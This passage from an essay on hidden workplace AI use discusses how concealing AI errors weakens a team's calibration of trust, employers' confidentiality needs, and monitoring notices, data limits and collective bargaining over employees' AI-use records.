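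Because the lecturer stayed silent, those colleagues missed a chance to learn where AI fails and calibrate their trust in it. People overestimate an AI when they don't hear about its failures, and underestimate it when they don't hear about its successes. If Omar secretly uses AI through a personal account, he can't warn Ruth that it misread a delivery clause without revealing that he used it.

A team could miss many warnings if its members don't tell each other about the mistakes they find. Suppose ten buyers use the same assistant, it makes a particular mistake in 2% of its answers, and each buyer checks ten answers a month. Each buyer has about an 18% chance of seeing the mistake that month, but there is about an 87% chance that at least one of them will see it and can warn the rest. If they all keep quiet, most of them will go on trusting the assistant with those clauses.

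This argument assumes that the buyers recognise the mistake when they see it. No study described here measured whether concealment makes a team's trust less accurate, so the argument is an inference from research on feedback. It would be weaker for a team whose members all use different assistants.

### What employers have to protect

Employers have good reasons to want control. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A supplier that gives Ruth's firm its prices in confidence can object if she pastes them into her personal account, even if nothing leaks. Laws on personal data may require the firm to know where information about customers and staff has gone.

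The same paper cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a security breach due to unapproved AI. Organisations with a lot of such use paid $670,000 more per breach on average. The AI use may not have caused all of the extra cost, since firms that can't control AI may have weak security in general.

Employer control can help with accuracy as well as confidentiality. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with critical infrastructure, warns that personal accounts make AI use harder to see and audit. If an operator bases a decision on a wrong answer from a chatbot on a personal account, investigators may never find the answer. With an employer account, Ruth's firm could collect the assistant's mistakes and tell everybody which clauses it gets wrong. But it would need some of the records that make employees afraid to use the account.

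### Notice, limits and a say for employees

The simplest remedy is to tell employees about monitoring, but giving a reason for it may not be enough to reassure them. Lee and colleagues tested a one-sentence justification and found no detectable effect, although they didn't try explaining each kind of monitoring separately. A notice also shouldn't be judged by whether it raises trust. If the firm reads chats, an honest notice should make employees more careful about what they type, and if it only counts log-ins, the notice should reassure those who think it reads every word.

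The notice should cover accuracy too. The firm could say that it has approved the assistant for confidential contracts and has tested it on missing clauses but not on penalties. Ruth would then know that the firm's approval allows her to put a contract into the assistant but doesn't show that its answers about penalties are accurate.

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Employees who said their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. This may be because keen users pay more attention to their employer's plans. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported larger gains in productivity. None of these figures measure whether employees followed good advice from AI and rejected bad advice.

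There is better evidence for limiting what a firm collects than for explaining why it collects it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, what the firm monitored affected people far more than how often it monitored them. A separate work profile on an employee's own phone limits what the employer can collect, though it doesn't hide chats in an employer account. Almog's results suggest also limiting who sees individual choices. Ruth's firm could count the assistant's errors by type of clause without showing her manager how often she took its advice. The firm might still need named records for a security investigation, but it could let only a few people open them and require a reason each time.

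These limits depend on the firm keeping its word. Weibel, Schafheitle and van der Werff (2023) address this problem in *Smart Tech is all Around us*. They argue that employees normally trust their employer without thinking much about it, until technology that records their work surprises them in small ways. For example, Ruth might get an automatic warning about something she has just typed and realise that the firm's software checks her prompts. She would then start looking for signs of whether her employer means well.

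Weibel and colleagues recommend both symbolic and substantive responses. Symbolic measures give employees a new explanation of what the technology is for, while substantive measures bring the interests of employer and employee closer together, partly by making the employer depend more on its staff. Their paper is theoretical and offers no new data. The substantive measures matter more for calibration, because a reassuring speech, like an AI assistant's apology, could raise trust without changing anything else.

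Giving employees a say over their data is a substantive measure, but its effect depends on whether they have that say individually or as a group. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted the right to sell their work data for AI development. Their economic model suggests that an individual right to sell could backfire. Suppose Ruth's firm can train a useful AI purchasing model on either her records or Omar's. If one of them refuses to sell, the firm can buy the other's records, so neither can ask for much. If they bargain together, the firm gets both sets of records or neither, so they can ask for a share of what the model earns.

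With collective ownership, workers in the model share what they know, and both they and the firm are better off than without AI. The model leaves out disagreements among workers, which a real union or works council would have to settle.

Employees could also negotiate how the firm uses records of their work with AI. An agreement might let the firm use the chats to find the assistant's mistakes but not to rank staff by how much they rely on it. Omar could then report the misread delivery clause without giving his manager a reason to mark him down. No one has yet tested whether such an agreement would lead people to report more errors and rely on AI more appropriately.
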